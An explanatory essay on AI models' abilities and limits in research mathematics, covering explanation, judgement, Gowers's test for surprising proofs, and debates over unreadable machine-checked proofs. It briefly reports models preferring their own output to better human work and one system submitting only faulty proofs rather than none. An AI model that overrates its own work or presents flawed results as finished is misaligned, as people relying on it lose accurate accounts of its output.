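Explanation is one of the models' weakest skills. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) reports that models spend several paragraphs on elementary details and then hide the key point in a turn of phrase. Henry Yuen and Dana Moshkovitz made much the same complaint about OpenAI's proofs. But Pixton (2026), a mathematician at the University of Michigan, thinks that in 2026 talking to models began, on balance, to improve his own understanding, though the effect is still small.

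Models do much better at transferring ideas. The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture applied class field towers to points in a plane, and mathematicians soon used related methods on other problems. Earlier in 2026, Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* found that the systems reasoned soundly but were still mostly rehashing techniques from the literature. "Rehashing" is fair when the technique was already standard for the problem, but not when a model finds a new use for it.

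Language models can also shorten proofs, as Claude and several of Anthropic's staff did with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Because people took part, we don't know how much of the simplification Claude would have found alone.

The evidence about judgement is less favourable. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The tasks were not in pure mathematics, but Idrissi has likewise seen little evidence that models can develop a theory over time or decide which results should organise a paper.

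The coordinator's judgement in the zeta search was mixed. It was slow to use the crucial negative result but quickly identified a subagent's unfinished inequality as valuable.

How well models detect their own mistakes seems to depend on the system. In First Proof's October round, Siege submitted no proof for half the problems, while Humanize submitted only faulty proofs. Idrissi asks two or three other models to find faults in promising arguments. Their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

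A person who could apply class field theory to plane geometry could normally explain to a colleague why it works there. Models have the first skill, which is rarer, without reliably having the second, so a model's success at one task is weaker evidence of its other abilities than a person's would be. This doesn't justify concluding that models understand nothing, but it would be wrong to assume they know everything a human author of the same proof would know.

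### Proofs that surprise and then seem natural

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), Tim Gowers proposed a test that could distinguish a deep idea from a lucky combination. He would take it as a good sign that models had reached human level on many more problems if their proofs used methods that are "new and surprising but that with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural" and are also hard to find by accident.

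Gowers's example is the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. In the card game Set, each card has four features with three options each, and certain triples of cards form a "set". The largest collection without such a triple has 20 of the 81 cards. The cap-set problem asks how fast this maximum grows with the number of features. The proof greatly improved the known bounds with a method utterly different from anything Gowers had thought of trying. Others soon understood the method and used it widely.

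Gowers thought that models in August worked differently from people. They were fast and could draw on a huge amount of mathematics, so they could try many ideas that a person would consider unlikely to work. People have what he calls a nose for progress, which lets them discard most of the search tree. Experts who were amazed by a result often decided, after reading the proof, that a suitable person could have found it easily with a small hint. GPT-5.6 Pro often gave Gowers approaches that stopped looking promising once he thought about them. It would also present a reduction of his question to a narrower one, then four more, without obvious progress.

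He considered whether models are simply better at finding counterexamples. This view is attractive because a solver looking for a single object can keep guessing until one works, as The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explains. But the logical form of a statement is a poor guide to how people prove it. Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes formally asserts that there is a number beyond which this always holds, yet nobody would call his proof the discovery of an example.

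Gowers therefore looked at methods of searching. One can test standard examples or pick a random object, and speed helps with both. One can also try to prove the opposite of what one wants and study why the proof fails, or leave an object unspecified and add properties as the argument requires them. The last two methods depend more on judging whether the work is making progress. In the zeta search, the subagent E2 did something like trying to prove the opposite when it reversed a failing plan. The Navier–Stokes agents seem to have done something like adding properties as needed when they shaped the vortex to suit the pulses.

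A huge search is also an unlikely explanation for some of the successes. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) describes a piece of PhD-level research that the model produced in about an hour, without serious mathematical input from Gowers. Most of OpenAI's October results came from short searches, and relatively few were counterexamples.

None of the main results clearly passes Gowers's test yet. The code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture surprised Moshkovitz but did not strike her as natural. The chain of √X lifts behind the Riemann hypothesis may be surprising enough, but few people can tell whether it seems natural. The zeta argument looks natural in hindsight, but it was less surprising than the cap-set proof because other mathematicians had come so close. These verdicts may change, since results take time to seem natural.

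Even a clear pass would leave some doubt, because a surprising idea may already be in the training data. Gowers suggests giving carefully chosen problems to weaker models that have seen little of the mathematical literature. He also wonders what would happen if training penalised a model for exploring too many dead ends. At present, a fast model with broad knowledge has little need to prune its search as people must.

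### What people want from a proof

A reader might not care whether the model understands anything as long as its proof makes the subject clearer. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, held in 1994 that this is the purpose of proofs in general. He asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems (Collas, 2026). He also wrote, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves," which Bessis (2026) uses as an epigraph in *The fall of the theorem economy*. Idrissi can fairly say that mathematicians did not invent this standard to console themselves when machines became good at proofs, since Thurston's essay is three decades old.

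This question had already come up in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and that none of these could occur in such a map. Reducing infinitely many maps to a finite list was an insight, and the computer checked the list by brute force.

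According to *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026), Thomas Tymoczko asked in 1979 whether an argument too large for anyone to survey should count as a proof. Georges Gonthier later formalised the four-colour theorem and had a computer check the whole argument. This removed doubt about whether the theorem is true, but it didn't give a short reason why four colours are enough for any map.

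Also in 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem by reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it. They were attacking the idea that long mechanical proofs could make computer programs trustworthy. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) interprets them as saying that mechanical checking may work perfectly well but does not make mathematics trustworthy. In their view, only readers can do that, and nobody reads long mechanical proofs.

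The Riemann hypothesis is a hard case for this view, because the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed a proof that nobody had read. They trusted the result because people had studied the checking process: they had examined the statement, written several checkers and used Lean for years. So people can become confident that a theorem is true without reading its proof, though reading it may still be the only way to learn why it is true.

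### DeMillo and Lipton's reply to the October release

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the 1979 argument to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. They call the release an industrial pollution of mathematics, because a company can now produce arguments at almost no cost while human attention remains scarce. They consider a proof that a machine has verified but nobody can read "an intellectual dead end", because people can learn from it only that the checker accepted it.

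Part of their case concerns definitions. Euler's formula relates the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a solid with flat faces by V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cubic hole sealed inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler had assumed that solids have no holes or cavities, and mathematicians needed another century of counterexamples and argument to get the definition right. A Lean proof can't correct a definition in this way, because it takes the definition as given.

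DeMillo and Lipton also doubt the proof checkers. They report that during the summer of 2026 Lean's kernel accepted an invalid AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The independent checker nanoda missed the error too, because it had the same flaw as the kernel. Separate checkers are therefore less independent than they seem. Still, formally verified checkers such as Breitner's make a similar failure less likely for the Riemann hypothesis.

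Their most important claim, that a manuscript is effectively useless if a graduate student cannot learn a new way of thinking from it, is too strong. Cao, Chi and Nie proved a new theorem about fluids using only OpenAI's blowup solution and its properties, so they did not need to understand how the solution was constructed. Idrissi also points out that knowing a statement is true can have enormous value even if the proof explains nothing.

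DeMillo and Lipton are also too quick to treat machine results as computation. They describe a rise from 40% to 60% in the proven share of zeros on the critical line as "computational engineering". If they mean the August result, this is wrong, because the argument relied on a few inequalities that fit on a page, not on counting zeros. They do accept that a machine might produce a fragment of real insight, which people would then have to extract, criticise and absorb.

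The proposed remedy is for OpenAI to choose one result, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain the proof and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so the company would face no unfair barrier, but the speaker would first have to understand the proof.

### Using up good problems

David Bessis thinks mathematicians have long rewarded theorems even when the real achievement was something else. He considers a theorem about abstract structures called Garside categories his second-best result, though its proof takes only a few pages after the preliminaries. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He never submitted the paper to a journal, but he then used one of its definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation.

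Bessis calls the visible theorems and deductions "official math" and the intuition behind them "secret math". When only people could prove hard theorems, a proof was good evidence that someone had done the secret math too. Idrissi explains that Tao makes a related point using Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it directly. Solving problems, building theories and training students used to support one another, so mathematicians could use one as a measure of the others, but AI is now separating these activities.

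If part of a problem's value is what people learn while working on it, a solution that nobody can learn from may be a loss. According to DeMillo and Lipton, Tao worries that machine-generated solutions contaminate problems by discouraging people from looking for other, more illuminating routes. For example, an unreadable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1850 might have removed the reason for much of the work that the problem inspired in algebraic number theory.

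Bessis describes a small case of the same thing without AI. He thinks his best theorem is one he announced in an informal remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote up. He hoped a young mathematician would develop it, but later realised that claiming the result had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

But a solved problem can still be worth working on. DeMillo and Lipton mention the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are among large numbers. Erdős and Selberg found an elementary proof half a century after the first one, and mathematicians greatly admired it. So the danger Tao describes depends on whether mathematicians give credit for a second, clearer proof. If they do, people will still have a reason to work on the problem.

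### Why others see a gain

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues against reserving problems for people. He asks us to imagine cancer researchers who refuse a cure that AI could find in weeks because they value the slow process of experimenting. If mathematical problems matter to the public, he says, refusing to let AI solve them needs a justification. If they don't matter, mathematicians have to explain why anyone should pay for the work. He also expects solved problems to lead to deeper questions, as they always have.

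The analogy is limited because a patient benefits from a drug without knowing how it works, whereas much of pure mathematics becomes useful through the ideas people take from it. Juhász partly allows for this, since he is talking about proofs that people can read and check, which give others new techniques to study and generalise. His argument fits the unit-distance disproof and the five-page paper on invariant subspaces very well, but it is a much weaker defence of 17 million lines of Lean.

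Mark Braverman of Princeton thinks mathematicians should respond by taking more responsibility for deciding what matters. People may accuse them of moving the goalposts, but Braverman replies that doing so is their job. If someone invented a way to make gold, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering its price the same day. Proofs that are easy to produce similarly change what a proof is worth, and no machine can decide which questions people should care about. Braverman thinks it is up to mathematicians to make something of the new proofs, and he does not claim that the proofs already give us more understanding.

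This will take time, but perhaps less than the word "flood" suggests. Referees in First Proof's June round spent 12 hours per proof. At that rate, one person would need about 8,700 hours, or a little over four years of work, for a first reading of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, though the longest ones would take far longer than 12 hours each. Writing readable accounts is slower. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren took about two months to write theirs for Navier–Stokes, or four months of work if both worked full time. At four months each, accounts of the 372 problems in the release would take about 124 years of work, or 1.5% of what America's 8,000 academic research mathematicians do in a year.

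The average does not reflect the shortage of specialists who can read some of these proofs. Idrissi stresses that somebody must find, connect and explain the useful results, and that universities will have to give people time and recognition for doing so.
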